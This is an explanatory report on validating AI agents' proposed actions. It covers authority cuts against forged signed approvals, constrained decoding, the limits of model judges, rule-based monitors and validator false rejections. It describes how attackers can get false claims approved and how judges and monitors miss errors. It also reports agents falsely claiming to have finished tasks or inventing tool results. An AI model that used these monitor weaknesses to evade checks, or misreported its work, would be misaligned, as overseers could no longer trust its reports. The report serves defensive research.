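A provenance check also accepts false information from a source entitled to supply it. *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a $100 expense reimbursement that the official record shows as not approved. An agent receives a message saying that the expense has been approved, with a signed proof. Before paying, the tool checks that the signatures are authentic and recent, that they cover this payment, and that enough authorized people have signed, but it can't check whether the claim is true.

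Zhu and colleagues define the authority cut as the smallest number of signers an attacker would have to compromise to produce a valid proof of a false claim. If *Q* is a group of signers whose joint approval is enough, then:

*authority cut = the size of the smallest Q*

The cut is the smallest number of managers an attacker must compromise to get a payment approved. It is one if a single manager can approve the payment, and two if any two of three managers must sign. This assumes that each manager controls their own credentials and that honest managers don't sign unsupported claims. If two managers share a password, an attacker may need to compromise only one of them.

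The researchers tested this with Llama 4 Maverick on 80 tasks. The system never acted on a false claim when an attacker controlled fewer signers than the cut, but acted on every one when the attacker controlled enough signers to reach it. This difference mostly confirms that the rules worked as designed. Llama was also the only model to pass a pilot that selected partly for expected behavior, so the result provides little evidence about how other models would respond.

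The tool's check did stop invalid proofs. In another test, Llama requested the forbidden action in 54.2% of cases with an invalid proof, Nemotron 3 Super in 52.1%, GPT-5.4 in 0.8%, and Claude Sonnet 5 in none. The tool carried out none of these requests.

In a separate experiment, authenticated approvals made Claude Sonnet 5 and Nemotron choose the protected action more often, by 33 to 42 percentage points when the claim was false and by similar amounts when it was true. The models couldn't see the official record, so they had no way to tell true claims from false ones, and the signature on an approval didn't make the claim more likely to be true.

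The paper supplier's account number has the same weakness. If the criminal persuades a clerk to change the register, the next payment will use an authorized number but go to the criminal's account. Requiring two people to approve changes to the register would raise the authority cut from one to two, but it might not help if both rely on the same forged letter or neither notices a typing error. Zhu and colleagues suggest combining checks on authority with an independent check of the facts, though they didn't test that combination. Before paying, the company could ask the bank whether the name on the account matches the supplier's.

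## Does a valid format make the content right?

All four groups want proposals to match a schema, but they disagree about how much that achieves. Supporters of strict structural checks expect them to improve the content as well as the form, because they force the model to write a well-formed refund proposal. Critics reply that a well-formed proposal may still be wrong, and that the shop was better off when a malformed one made the error visible.

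Every proposal is either right, malformed, or well formed but wrong. Constrained decoding eliminates malformed proposals by blocking tokens that would break the schema. A proposal whose only fault was a misspelled field name becomes right, but one that also had the wrong content becomes well formed but wrong. Enforcement can also spoil a proposal that would have been right without it. Whether it increases the number of right proposals overall depends on the model, the task and the software.

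### Right answers in the wrong format

The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard is a widely used test of tool use. A model receives a request and a list of functions, and a program compares the model's call with the expected one. Li, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *XGrammar-2*, used it to test their constrained-decoding software on four of Meta's Llama models. For Llama-3.2-3B, which has about 3 billion parameters, the software raised the share of calls that matched the schema from 41% to 100% and the share that were correct from 33% to 78%.

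If every correct call matched its schema, simple subtraction gives the share of calls that were well formed but wrong:

| Model | Correct | Malformed | Well formed but wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 6% → 33% | 78% → 0% | 16% → 67% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 33% → 78% | 59% → 0% | 8% → 22% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59% → 81% | 33% → 0% | 7% → 19% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 46% → 86% | 48% → 0% | 6% → 14% |

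With the format enforced, every model made more correct calls and more well-formed but wrong ones. The 3B model gained about three correct calls for each additional wrong one, while the 1B model gained about one correct call for every two additional wrong ones. If malformed calls do no harm, enforcement is worthwhile for the 3B model unless a wrong call does more than three times as much harm as a correct one does good. The harm might be that large for payments but probably not for weather lookups. This comparison leaves out retries, which would fix some malformed calls without constrained decoding.

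The 70B model did worse than the 8B model until Li and colleagues enforced the schema. A larger model in the same family is unlikely to be worse at understanding requests, so the 70B model's low score without enforcement was probably due to trouble with the format.

*Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (Dang and Ermon, 2026) provides clearer evidence that format alone can hide a model's ability. Diffusion language models fill in many tokens at once instead of writing from left to right. One of them, Dream-7B, got 63.9% of a set of realistic requests right when it wrote its calls in JSON, but only 22.4% when it wrote calls for the same requests and functions in Python style. Constrained decoding raised the scores to 71.5% and 69.7%, nearly closing the gap.

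Many of the errors behind that gap were trivial. Dream-7B wrote `ddirected_by` instead of `directed_by` when searching for a film, and `PerPage` instead of `perPage` in another call. It also called a nonexistent function, `todo.complete`, instead of calling `todo` with the type set to "complete". Constrained decoding prevented all three mistakes, and the resulting calls were correct.

### What remains when every call is valid

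Enforcing a schema can't fix any calls if the model already gets the format right. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, a single-author book of experiments, ran part of a later version of the Berkeley test with and without an enforced schema. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B produced valid calls every time without enforcement, and adding it left their accuracy unchanged at 55.5% and 54.5%.

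Enforcing the schema raised a third model, Qwen3-8B, from 84.5% valid calls to 100%, but its accuracy rose only from 52.0% to 57.5%. The gain in accuracy was about a third of the gain in validity. Verma suggests that it came from calls that were already right in substance, though the published results don't track individual calls. With the schema enforced, all three models wrote only valid calls, but more than four in ten of those calls were wrong.

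Both studies tested Llama-3.1-8B. Without enforcement, 67% of its calls matched the schema in the test by Li and colleagues, and 100% did in Verma's. The two studies used different versions of the benchmark, and Verma used only the benchmark's simplest calls. A developer therefore can't look up how many more of a given model's calls will match a schema once it is enforced, because that depends on the prompt and the tools.

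A schema also can't determine whether the model should have made a call at all. Verma included requests that none of the available functions could handle. Qwen3-8B correctly made no call in 91.5% of these cases, Llama-3.1-8B in 79.0%, and Mistral-7B in only 46.0%. On requests that did need a call, Llama and Mistral were almost equally accurate.

Dang and Ermon list three calls that satisfied the schema but disagreed with the expected answer:

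- A user asks to set an air conditioner to cool mode. The model also sets the fan to high and the temperature to 24 degrees, neither of which the user mentioned. The expected call uses a medium fan and no target temperature.
- A user asks how much sales tax applies to a $59.99 purchase in San Francisco. The model supplies the amount and the state but leaves out the county and city, which the schema treats as optional.
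- A user asks for the weather in Yosemite National Park, which she says is at Mariposa, California. The model includes the park's name in the location, while the expected answer has only "Mariposa, CA".

The third call may be harmless, because a real weather service might accept the longer name. The first two could have real effects, and a stricter schema wouldn't reliably prevent them. The fan has to accept "high" because some users want it. Making the city a required field would help with the San Francisco purchase, but if a user didn't name a city, the model might invent one.

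### When enforcement makes answers worse

Enforcement never lowered the number of correct calls in these tests, but Ray (2026), in *The Constraint Tax*, found that it can. The main experiment gave the same 1,000 problems to three small models with 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters. The problems covered arithmetic, logic, joining letters, tracking who holds an object, and a simplified tool call. In one condition, the prompt asked for JSON, and in another, the software enforced a schema with room only for the answer.

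Ray defines the constraint tax as the accuracy a model loses when the software enforces a format:

*tax = max(0, accuracy without enforcement − accuracy with enforcement)*

If enforcement helps, the tax is zero and Ray reports the gain separately. The averages for the three models were:

| Outcome | JSON requested in the prompt | Schema enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Valid format | 61.5% | 100.0% |
| Right answer, valid or not | 19.7% | 11.0% |
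| Right answer in a valid format | 12.0% | 11.0% |
| Wrong answer in a valid format | 49.5% | 88.9% |

Accuracy fell by almost half while validity rose to 100%. For an application that acts only on valid output, the number of usable right answers hardly changed, because many of the right answers without enforcement were in broken JSON. Enforcement mainly changed the errors. Without it, 38.5% of outputs were visibly broken, so the application could have rejected them. With it, nearly all of that share became valid output with a wrong answer. An engineer who tracked only the validity rate would have seen a large improvement.

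The arithmetic problems suggest that accuracy fell partly because the enforced schema had no field for calculations. When the prompt asked for JSON, the models reached the right answer 32.2% of the time, but only 3.3% of outputs were both right and valid, probably because the models wrote out their calculations where JSON doesn't permit them. With the schema enforced, accuracy fell to 5.3%.

On the object-tracking problems, enforcement lowered accuracy from 29.0% to 16.5%. Broken JSON can't explain the drop, because 98.7% of the outputs were already valid when the prompt asked for JSON. On the logic problems, however, enforcement raised the share of usable right answers from 27.2% to 33.3%.

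Enforcement lowered the two Qwen models' accuracy by 11.9 and 20.0 percentage points, but it raised SmolLM2-1.7B's because that model was bad at writing JSON without help. In a separate test, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy fell from 39.0% to 23.7%, so the loss wasn't limited to the very smallest models.

Showing a model a schema without enforcing it during generation may also replace some invalid calls with valid but useless ones. *Schema First Tool APIs for LLM Agents* (Sigdel and Baral, 2026) reports a pilot study in which a model received descriptions of the same tools either in prose or as JSON schemas. With schemas, the average number of invalid calls per run fell from 5.39 to 3.72, but the number of valid calls that did nothing useful for the task rose from 0.93 to 3.03. Giving the model detailed error messages as well changed neither average. This is weak evidence, because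 the study used a single model with 0.5 billion parameters that didn't complete any task in any condition.

### The 180-minute meeting

Ray's calendar test is the closest of these experiments to a real action proposal. Qwen2.5-1.5B had to turn 200 meeting requests into calls to a calendar tool. Each request gave the length, attendee, topic, date and starting time. Every call was valid both when the prompt asked for JSON and when the software enforced the schema, but the share with the right details fell from 91.5% to 48.0% with enforcement.

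In one case, the user asked for a 30-minute meeting with Leo. With the schema enforced, the model got the date, time, attendee and topic right but set the length to 180 minutes. The schema required only a whole number of at least 1, so 180 passed. A policy engine that lets the user schedule meetings would allow it, and a calendar would book three hours of Leo's afternoon.

Adding a maximum of 120 minutes to the schema would catch this error, but it would also block a three-hour workshop and miss a 30-minute meeting entered as 60. Comparing the proposal with the request would work better here, because the user stated the length.

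All 104 wrong calls had the wrong length, and 102 of them had no other mistake. The number of calls with only the topic wrong fell from seven to zero.

It's unclear why enforcement did so much damage, since this model's calls were already valid every time and the software should have had little to block. Ray doesn't isolate the cause. The software's grammar may have been narrower than the schema, for example by fixing the order of the fields or the spaces between them, which would have forced the model to write in an unfamiliar way. The software may also have handled numbers badly, since the meeting's length was the only number in the call. Either explanation would make this a fault in one combination of model and software, not a general drawback of using schemas.

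Other results in the paper also suggest that the software matters. SmolLM2's accuracy changed when Ray switched between two popular programs for running models, while the Qwen results stayed about the same. Whatever the cause, a developer who checked only for valid JSON would not have noticed the problem. Ray recommends measuring accuracy with and without enforcement before relying on it, and tracking the share of outputs that are valid but wrong.

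### The request or the enforcement

A developer could respond to Ray's results by turning off constrained decoding and asking for JSON in the prompt, but Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) found in *The Format Tax* that this would avoid only a small part of the loss. They gave six open-weight models (which anyone can download) problems in competition mathematics, graduate-level science and logic. The models answered freely or in one of four formats, including JSON, with and without enforcement.

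Asking for a format lowered accuracy by an average of 3.9 percentage points, and enforcing it lowered accuracy by another 1.6. The researchers found a statistically clear effect in 39 combinations of model, task and format, and in 36 of them, asking for the format was enough to lower accuracy. Enforcement raised the share of valid outputs from 55.7% to 92.2%, while accuracy fell from 57.3% to 55.7%. Accuracy was 61.5% when the models answered freely.

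This is probably because asking for JSON changes how much a model writes before it gives its answer. In 71% of comparisons, the structured response was shorter than the free-form one. Right answers were most likely to become wrong when the format made the response much shorter or much longer.

Verma reached the opposite conclusion in a test on school-level math problems. Asking three models for JSON changed their scores only slightly, from a gain of 5.7 points to a loss of 3.4. Enforcing JSON lowered the score by 1.2 points for Qwen3-8B, 4.4 for gpt-oss-20b, and 25.3 for Llama-3.1-8B.

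The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Lee and colleagues report averages over many combinations, while Verma's conclusion depends heavily on one model, Llama-3.1-8B, which Lee and colleagues didn't test. The mathematics problems and prompts also differed. The measurements are also easy to get wrong. In Verma's first run, Qwen3-8B answered only 27.2% of the problems correctly without any format, compared with its usual 92% or so, because it used up its token limit on reasoning before it reached an answer.

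Llama-3.1-8B lost 25.3 points on mathematics but nothing on function calls. This suggests that enforcing a format does the most harm when the model has to work something out as it writes. Most function calls require the model to choose a tool and copy values from the request. This doesn't explain the 180-minute meeting, where the model only had to copy the number 30. A software fault seems more likely there.

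### Reasoning first and formatting afterwards

Ray blames a different stage than Lee and colleagues do, but both recommend letting the model solve the problem before it has to produce the format. In the two-step version, the first prompt doesn't mention JSON, and the model answers in ordinary text. The model or a program then puts that answer into the schema.

Suppose a customer bought a set of five mugs for $60 and two arrived broken, so the model has to work out a partial refund. If it must write `amount_usd` immediately, it may guess $30, which is under the refund limit and less than the customer paid. If it reasons first, it can divide $60 by five, multiply by two, and put $24 in the field.

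Ray tested this remedy on four small models:

| How the model answered | Valid format | Right answer in a valid format |
|---|---|---|
| JSON requested in the prompt | 70.0% | 24.5% |
| Enforced schema with only an answer field | 99.0% | 26.8% |
| Enforced schema with reasoning and answer fields | 97.8% | 36.5% |
| Free reasoning, then formatting | 100.0% | 40.7% |

The test had only 20 examples of each kind of problem, and Ray treats the results as a guide to design rather than proof that the remedy always works. Adding a reasoning field achieved much of the improvement without a separate formatting step. The developer should put that field before the answer, because most models write from left to right and can't use reasoning they haven't written yet. The application can delete the field before sending the proposal to the policy engine.

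Lee and colleagues found stronger evidence in their larger experiment. The two-step method clearly improved accuracy over answering directly in the required format in 42 of 72 combinations of model, task and format, and clearly lowered it in two. They also tested hidden reasoning, which many newer models can write before their visible answer. Turning it on improved accuracy in 43 combinations but lowered it in 11.

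The two-step method takes longer and uses about twice as many tokens. If a model does the formatting in the second step, it can also introduce mistakes. These can be avoided by having the first answer end with labeled values, such as "Order: 48213" and "Refund: $24.00", that ordinary code can copy into the schema. Reasoning first doesn't supply missing facts, so it can't help a model that doesn't know which lamp the customer means.

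### Larger and newer models

Ray's findings come from models with about 3 billion parameters or fewer, which companies mostly use on phones or inexpensive computers. Ray tested them on synthetic problems and doesn't claim to know at what model size the constraint tax disappears. Lee and colleagues found losses in open-weight models with up to 32 billion parameters, so using a larger model doesn't seem to be enough to remove the loss.

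Some newer commercial models seem to have largely overcome the loss of accuracy that structured output can cause. Lee and colleagues found little or no average loss when they asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4-nano for structured answers. When they enforced JSON, Claude Haiku's average accuracy was 1.6 points higher than when it answered freely, and Grok's was 4.3 points higher. The older GPT-5-nano lost 5.2 points when the researchers asked for a format and 8.0 when they enforced one. It isn't clear what made the difference, because the companies don't publish how they train these models.

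These are their companies' small or fast models, and neither Ray nor Lee and colleagues tested a flagship model. A stronger model can probably handle a problem and a format together more easily, but these experiments don't establish that. Lee and colleagues also warn against applying their results to function calling, where a schema can rule out wrong calls as well as badly formatted ones.

Even a newer model can fail badly with a format it hasn't learned to use. GPT-5.4-nano handled enforced JSON well, but enforcing XML, another common data format, lowered its score on competition mathematics by 59 points. It sometimes filled the answer field with a placeholder such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" instead of solving the problem. The XML was valid and would have passed a schema that accepts any text in that field.

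## What a plausibility check cannot detect

A customer who has bought two lamps writes, "Please refund the lamp," and the model proposes refunding one of them. The message, the order records and the proposal may be identical whichever lamp she meant. If they are, no model judge, however capable, can tell whether the refund is for the right lamp.

### The limit on every validator

What a validator sees about a proposal, such as the customer's message, the order record and the proposed arguments, is its evidence. Let *P* be the distribution of evidence among right proposals, meaning how often each kind occurs, and let *Q* be the distribution among wrong ones. Here are some invented figures for a shop's refunds, on the assumption that nothing else in the evidence helps:

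| Which order the message points to | Right refunds (*P*) | Wrong refunds (*Q*) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The order in the proposal | 60% | 5% | +55 |
| Either of two orders | 38% | 60% | −22 |
| A different order | 2% | 35% | −33 |

A few wrong refunds match the message and a few right ones don't, because customers sometimes mistype their order numbers.

Within each row, the validator has the same evidence for right and wrong refunds, so it must accept the same share of both. If *V(x)* is the chance that it accepts a proposal with evidence *x*, then:

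*acceptance rate for right proposals − acceptance rate for wrong ones = sum over x of V(x) × (P(x) − Q(x))*

This gap is largest when the validator accepts only the rows where *P* exceeds *Q*, which here means only refunds that match the message. It would then accept 60% of right refunds and 5% of wrong ones, a gap of 55 percentage points.

That maximum is called the total variation distance between *P* and *Q*. It is 0 if right and wrong proposals produce each piece of evidence equally often, and 1 if they never produce the same evidence. Choi, Jeong and colleagues (2026) prove in *ResidualAuth* that no verifier working from a transcript can exceed this distance, even one that decides partly at random.

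The validator with the largest gap rejects 40% of correct refunds, so the shop might not want it. If the shop also accepts refunds when the message fits either order, it will accept 98% of correct refunds but also 65% of incorrect ones.

A better judge makes fewer mistakes reading the message, so it gets closer to 55 points, but it can't pass 55 because its ability doesn't change what the customer wrote. Longer reasoning can't raise that limit, and neither can a majority vote among judges with the same evidence.

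More information can raise the limit. Suppose the judge also learns which order the customer opened on the shop's returns page before she wrote. The "either of two orders" row then splits in two:

| Message fits either order, and the customer opened | Right refunds | Wrong refunds | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The order in the proposal | 36% | 6% | +30 |
| The other order | 2% | 54% | −52 |

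The limit rises to 85 points. A judge can now accept 96% of right refunds and only 11% of wrong ones.

Extra information can't lower the limit, since a validator could always ignore it. It raises the limit only if it tends to differ between right and wrong proposals. Telling the validator the color of the shop's logo, for example, wouldn't raise it.

In practice, an organization won't know *P* and *Q*. It can measure the gap its current validator achieves, which gives a minimum for the distance between them, but a small gap could result from a poor validator or from inadequate evidence. Researchers can tell these causes apart by building pairs of cases that look identical to the validator but have opposite correct answers.

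### The same model with more to read

Choi and colleagues built such pairs for permission decisions. In their example, an organization lets one agent export data, and that agent passes the permission to a second agent. The organization then withdraws the first agent's permission. The second agent may still export the data only if it also received permission from the organization directly.

GPT-5.6 received a summary of each history, at most 256 tokens long. In all 32 pairs, the two summaries were identical although the right decisions were opposite. The model got 32 of 64 decisions right, the same score as giving one answer to both halves of every pair. With the full histories, it got 62 of 64 right. An engineer who saw only the first score might have paid for a stronger model, although the summaries were the problem.

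A validator can also decline to decide. Behera and Payal (2026), in *Post-Audit Mirage*, work out how much this helps when a safe update to an agent and a harmful one produce the same test records. If the validator declines with probability *r*, it must approve or reject the rest, and it does so in the same proportions for both updates. In at least one of the two cases, its chance of making the wrong decision is therefore:

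*chance of a wrong decision ≥ (1 − r) / 2*

A validator that declines 20% of the time will be wrong at least 40% of the time in one of the cases. It can avoid such errors completely only by declining every time.

Behera and Payal then gave a monitor new information, namely the harm that followed each simulated update. After 20,000 attempted observations, the monitor classified each of 272 safe and 272 harmful updates correctly in at least 16 of 20 simulated runs. In separate, harder tests, it became reliable in only 4 of 18 settings. It needed more data when the harm was close to the permitted level, the affected group was rare, or some outcomes were missing.

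For a shop, complaints and reversed refunds play the same role. They can show that refunds for customers with two similar orders often go wrong, but they arrive after the shop has paid the refund, so they can only improve the check on later refunds.

### Errors that nothing contradicts

The 180-minute meeting was easy to catch in principle, because the user had asked for 30 minutes. A refund on the wrong order number is just as easy to catch if the customer typed the correct one. Both errors contradict the request, so a validator that misses them either didn't receive the request or processed it incorrectly.

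Other errors contradict a fact that is available elsewhere but wasn't sent to the validator. For example, the customer may have identified the lamp ten messages earlier, in text the application has since cut to save space. In such cases, the shop should adjust the validator's input before modifying the validator itself.

If the customer has only ever written "the lamp", nothing contradicts either refund until the shop asks her. Her answer is new evidence that even a simple program could use.

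*Q* can also change when someone tries to deceive the validator. A criminal who forges an invoice will copy the features of genuine ones, which brings *Q* closer to *P* and lowers the limit. Provenance can raise the limit again by adding where the account number came from, which the criminal can't easily forge.

*A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks* (2025) notes that some false claims are easy to detect because they break a rule of arithmetic or conflict with a well-documented fact, while others take about as much expertise to detect as producing the right answer would. A judge has an advantage over the proposing model only on errors that are easy to detect, which weakens the argument that judging a proposal is easier than making one.

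### What the judges missed in Gurram's experiment

In Gurram's study, altering one argument in the agent's call raised the share of wrong outcomes from 52.4% to 74.5%. He made the change after the agent had written the call, so the agent could recover only by noticing that the result looked wrong and trying again. The study also shows how badly judges can do when their evidence leaves out the error.

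Gurram scored the runs with a program that checked which tools the agent called, which arguments the tools actually ran with, what changed in the stored data, and whether the final answer reported the right values. The tools were simulated, so the program could work out the right result for each task. Across the 1,085 pairs of runs, 286 right outcomes became wrong and 47 wrong ones became right.

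The effect varied widely among the seven models. The error rate rose by 36.0 percentage points for GPT-3.5-Turbo and 24.6 for GPT-4.1-mini, but by only 0.6 for Gemini-2.0-Flash. Gemini's increase was small because it rarely made a call that could be altered, not because it was more robust. It ran no tool in 165 of its 175 altered runs, and about 95% of its outcomes were wrong with or without the alteration.

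Gurram also had three models (GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5-Flash and GPT-4o-mini) judge the same runs by majority vote. By their verdicts, the error rate was 67.2% without the altered argument and 69.7% with it, a rise of 2.5 points that is small enough to be due to chance. In the runs where the altered call executed and no call failed validation, the error rate rose 9.6 points by the judges' verdicts and 44.7 points by the program's measure. On a simpler test, which checked the answer for words from the reference text, the agents scored slightly better with the altered argument.

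The judges did so badly largely because they were told to check each answer against a stored reference, and the references described the task instead of giving the right answer. One reference is "Weather analysis for Mumbai". Of the 356 non-empty references in the test sample, none included a value that wasn't already in the user's request.

Suppose an agent asks for London's weather, receives Manchester's, and reports the temperature as London's. The answer agrees with a reference that mentions London's weather. When an altered call ran without an error, the wrong value Gurram had inserted appeared in only 22.1% of the final answers. The judges also marked about two-thirds of the unaltered runs as wrong, so there were fewer runs marked as right that the altered argument could change to wrong.

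Three human annotators with the same references had the same problem. They all agreed on 91 of the 100 runs they labeled, which would normally suggest reliable labels, but their majority disagreed with Gurram's program on 18 runs. He checked those 18 against the correct tool results, which supported the program in 16 cases and the annotators in none, with two unclear. In eight of the 18, the agent had run no tool and had described a plausible result instead.

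*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) reports a similar weakness in judges that check whether agents are falsely claiming to have finished a task. The judges seemed to rely on confident closing language or on how much the agent had done, rather than on whether the data had changed. For the same amount of human review, a simple classifier based on word frequencies found four to eight times as many false claims as the best judge.

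Gurram's judges scored final answers after the tools had run, so his result doesn't show that judges fail when they check proposals before execution. Many of the altered arguments contradicted the user's request, so a validator that compared the city in the call with the city in the request could have caught them. Gurram tried a comparison of this kind, and it separated altered runs from unaltered ones. He treats that only as a direction for further work, because the way he created the errors partly guaranteed the result.

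The size of the effect may not apply to current agents, because the tools were simulated, the models were old, and all the agents used a harness (the software that connects a model to its tools) with two unusual faults. The harness didn't show the models the tools' schemas, and if a model wrote a tool call and a final answer together, it accepted the answer without running the call. When GPT-4o-mini received the schemas in a new set of unaltered runs, its accuracy rose from 28.2% to 54.5%.

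### A monitor that mostly withheld answers

Gurram also tested a monitor made of simple rules, with no language model. It withheld the agent's answer after a second failed tool call, or if the answer contained a number that no tool had returned. It took about seven millionths of a second per run.

On 600 tasks with GPT-4o-mini, the monitor withheld a third of all answers, and the share of wrong answers fell from 55.8% to 32.8%. Most of that drop came from withholding so many answers, because a withheld answer can't count as wrong. Withholding the same number at random would have lowered the share to 37.1%, so only about four of the 23 points came from selecting wrong answers better than chance.

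Those figures came from the word-matching test. When Gurram rescored the runs with his more reliable program, even the four points disappeared. The monitor withheld answers on 186 tasks, and in a separate run without the monitor, the agent got 100 of those tasks wrong. A random selection of 186 tasks would have been expected to include 130 that the agent got wrong. Some of the difference may come from variation between runs, but there was no sign that the monitor could pick out wrong answers.

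One rule, which checked for numbers that hadn't come from a tool, was at fault because it wrongly counted list numbering and parts of dates.

The rule about failed calls couldn't detect a wrong argument that fitted the schema, because the call ran normally. It triggered in 3.2% of runs with such an argument and 3.5% of runs of the same tasks without one. A validator can appear to work simply by blocking many proposals, so tests should compare it with one that rejects the same share at random.

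### Judges that check the proposal before it runs

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Judges Follow the Reference*, provide more direct evidence about checks before execution. They asked seven models to judge whether proposed arguments were right. Five were ordinary language models with up to 27 billion parameters, and two were designed to return a probability instead of text.

In one task, a user wants to rent a car at Perth Airport and return it at Brisbane Airport. The agent searches for cars and proposes looking up one of them by its correct ID. The search result is 8,560 characters long, but the judge receives only the first 1,000, which don't include the ID. The researchers showed this proposal to four of the judges, and all of them rejected it. The researchers trimmed the text on purpose because deployed agents also shorten or remove old tool results.

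To compare judges fairly, Ma and colleagues set each one's threshold so that it accepted 80% of all correct arguments. On a set of tasks with long tool results, the judges accepted correct values 56 to 81 percentage points less often when the trimming had removed the source, and the drop was 57 points even for the largest judge.

The researchers then tested whether judges become uncertain when the source is missing. In 257 requests, they moved the correct value into a list returned by an earlier tool call, alongside seven wrong values. They placed the correct value either near the top, where the judge could see it, or past the point where the text was cut off. One wrong value was always visible.

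Four judges were scored by AUROC, the chance that a judge rates a randomly chosen right value above a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 50% is no better than a coin toss.

| What the judge received | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Shortened history, correct value visible | 92% to 99.9% |
| Shortened history, correct value cut off | 40% to 49% |
| Same, compared only with the visible wrong value | 27% to 40% |
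| Full history (three judges) | 98% to 99.9% |

Without the source, all four judges tended to prefer the wrong value in their input to the right one. A judge that accounted for the missing source would have rated the two about equally. Three of the judges could receive the full history, and with it the same models were almost always right.

A judge can also have the information and fail to use it. If a user doesn't mention an optional setting, the right value is often the default given in the tool's schema. On a set of requests with nothing removed, judges could read the default but still accepted correct defaults 14 to 51 points less often than values stated in the conversation. For Qwen3-8B, one of the smaller judges, the full history even lowered AUROC by 13.8 points on values that didn't match any text in the history. More information raises the limit on how well a judge can perform,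 but it can also distract a judge that was already far below that limit.

To fix this, Ma and colleagues have another model read the full history, without seeing the proposed value, and write down what the value should be and where it comes from. The judge then compares the proposal with this reference. On the 257 requests with the correct value cut off, this raised all four judges' scores to at least 98.4%. On the tasks with long tool results, the reference helped the largest judge more than reasoning before answering did. The judge scored 85.5% with the full history alone, 90.3% when it also reasoned, and 96.0% with the reference and no reasoning.

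The reference can introduce new errors. When Ma and colleagues changed it to name a wrong value, the judges' acceptance of wrong values rose by 20 to 58 points on two of the three sets of tasks. If the model that writes the reference misreads "next Friday", the judge will probably approve the wrong date. They recommend sending high-stakes calls to a person or to a check that doesn't depend on the judge. They didn't test any flagship commercial models, which may make better use of what they read.

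*AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026) included larger judges. Six models, from 20 billion parameters up to GPT-5.4, scored planned sequences of tool calls. The researchers rewrote each request to make it vaguer while keeping the expected calls the same. On the vaguest requests, each judge agreed with the reference scores 77% to 82% of the time when it couldn't see the expected calls. Having the judges reason before scoring added at most 0.3 points.

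Judges of every size may have scored alike because the vague requests no longer contained the information they needed. But more detailed scoring instructions raised one judge's agreement by up to 6.5 points, so missing information wasn't the only constraint. The study's reference scores also check only the names of arguments, not their values, so a refund on the wrong order would get full marks.

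### Why most rejections can be mistakes

A validator that separates right proposals from wrong ones fairly well can still be wrong about most of those it rejects. Suppose it checks 1,000 proposals, of which 50 are wrong. If it rejects 60% of the wrong ones and 4% of the right ones, it rejects 30 wrong proposals and 38 right ones.

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right proposals | 912 | 38 | 950 |
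| Wrong proposals | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Total | 932 | 68 | 1,000 |

Twenty wrong proposals pass, and an employee who reviews the 68 rejections will find that 38 of them (56%) were mistaken. The validator is still useful because only about 2% of the proposals that pass are wrong, compared with 5% of all proposals before the check.

This happens because right proposals are so common that 4% of them outnumber 60% of the wrong ones. In general, if *w* is the share of proposals that are wrong, *c* the share of wrong ones that the validator catches, and *f* the share of right ones that it rejects, then:

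*share of rejections that are mistaken = (1 − w)f / ((1 − w)f + wc)*

The share of rejections that are mistaken rises as the proposing model gets better. If only 10 of the 1,000 proposals are wrong, the same validator catches six of them and rejects about 40 correct ones, so about 87% of its rejections are mistaken.

The validator in this example accepts 96% of right proposals and 40% of wrong ones, a gap of 56 points. In the refund example, a judge that has only the customer's message can reach a gap of at most 55 points. If it accepts 96% of right refunds, it can catch at most 38% of wrong ones. If it also has the order the customer opened on the returns page, it can catch 89%. Out of 1,000 proposals, it then lets through five or six wrong refunds and rejects 38 right ones.

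Real validators may reject far more than 4% of right proposals. *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026) describes a verifier that checked retail tasks after the agent finished them. It rejected 61% of the wrong outcomes and 17% of the right ones. 84% of its rejections were correct, but 60% of the outcomes it checked were wrong. If only 5% of proposals were wrong, a verifier with the same rates would reject about 30 wrong proposals and 165 right ones per 1,000 proposals, so about 85% of its rejections would be mistaken.

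False-alarm rates also differ greatly between judges. In *trajectory-judge* (2026), five ways of checking an agent's completed steps flagged between 0% and 100% of the fault-free runs. Two of the five flagged none, but the test was small enough that their true false-alarm rate could be as high as 4%, which produces 38 mistaken rejections in the example above. A shop would have to run a validator on about 750 correct proposals without a single rejection to be 95% confident that it rejects fewer than 0.4% of correct proposals.

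## What validation gains and what refusals cost

A validator that stops 30 wrong refunds and blocks 38 right ones, as in the example above, is worth having only if a wrong refund does more than about 1.3 times as much harm as a blocked right one. A shop can easily meet this condition, because a blocked refund usually means a short delay. In other settings, doing nothing is dangerous. For example, a chemical plant with a failed pump needs a response within minutes, so a validator that blocks the right command can cause a shutdown.

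Testing whether a validator helps therefore requires running the whole system with and without it and comparing the results, not just counting correct verdicts.

### Twenty faults in a simulated plant

Vyas and Mercangöz made this comparison with OperAItor, their simulated acetone plant. They wrote 20 scenarios with one to three faults each, such as a failed pump, a stuck heater, a leaking drum or a loss of cooling. Without an agent, the plant stopped in 18 of them.

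When the plant's monitoring software detects a fault, a model proposes up to three commands, such as starting a spare pump or lowering a target temperature. Code confirms the commands exist and their settings are in range. The proposal then goes to one of five configurations. The model can make up to four proposals per decision.

| Configuration | What a proposal needs | If all four proposals fail |
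|---|---|---|
| No validation | Nothing more | Doesn't apply |
| Model judge | Approval from a second call to the same model | No new command |
| Digital twin | Full recovery in a 30-minute simulation | The best proposal, if it beats doing nothing in the simulation |
| ADMIT without projection | Acceptable evidence, authority and procedure | No new command |
| ADMIT with projection | The same, plus a simulation that stays within safety limits | No new command |

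The plant's ordinary controllers and emergency shutdown system keep running in every case, and the agent can't override them.

The researchers used two schedules. In the first, GPT-5 nano could make a new decision every five minutes while a fault lasted. In the second, four models made a decision only after an event such as a new alarm. Each model faced each scenario once in each configuration, for a total of 500 runs. The table shows how many of the 20 scenarios ended with the plant stopped:

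| Model | No validation | Model judge | Digital twin | ADMIT without projection | ADMIT with projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano, every five minutes | 9 | 11 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| GPT-5 nano, after events | 7 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
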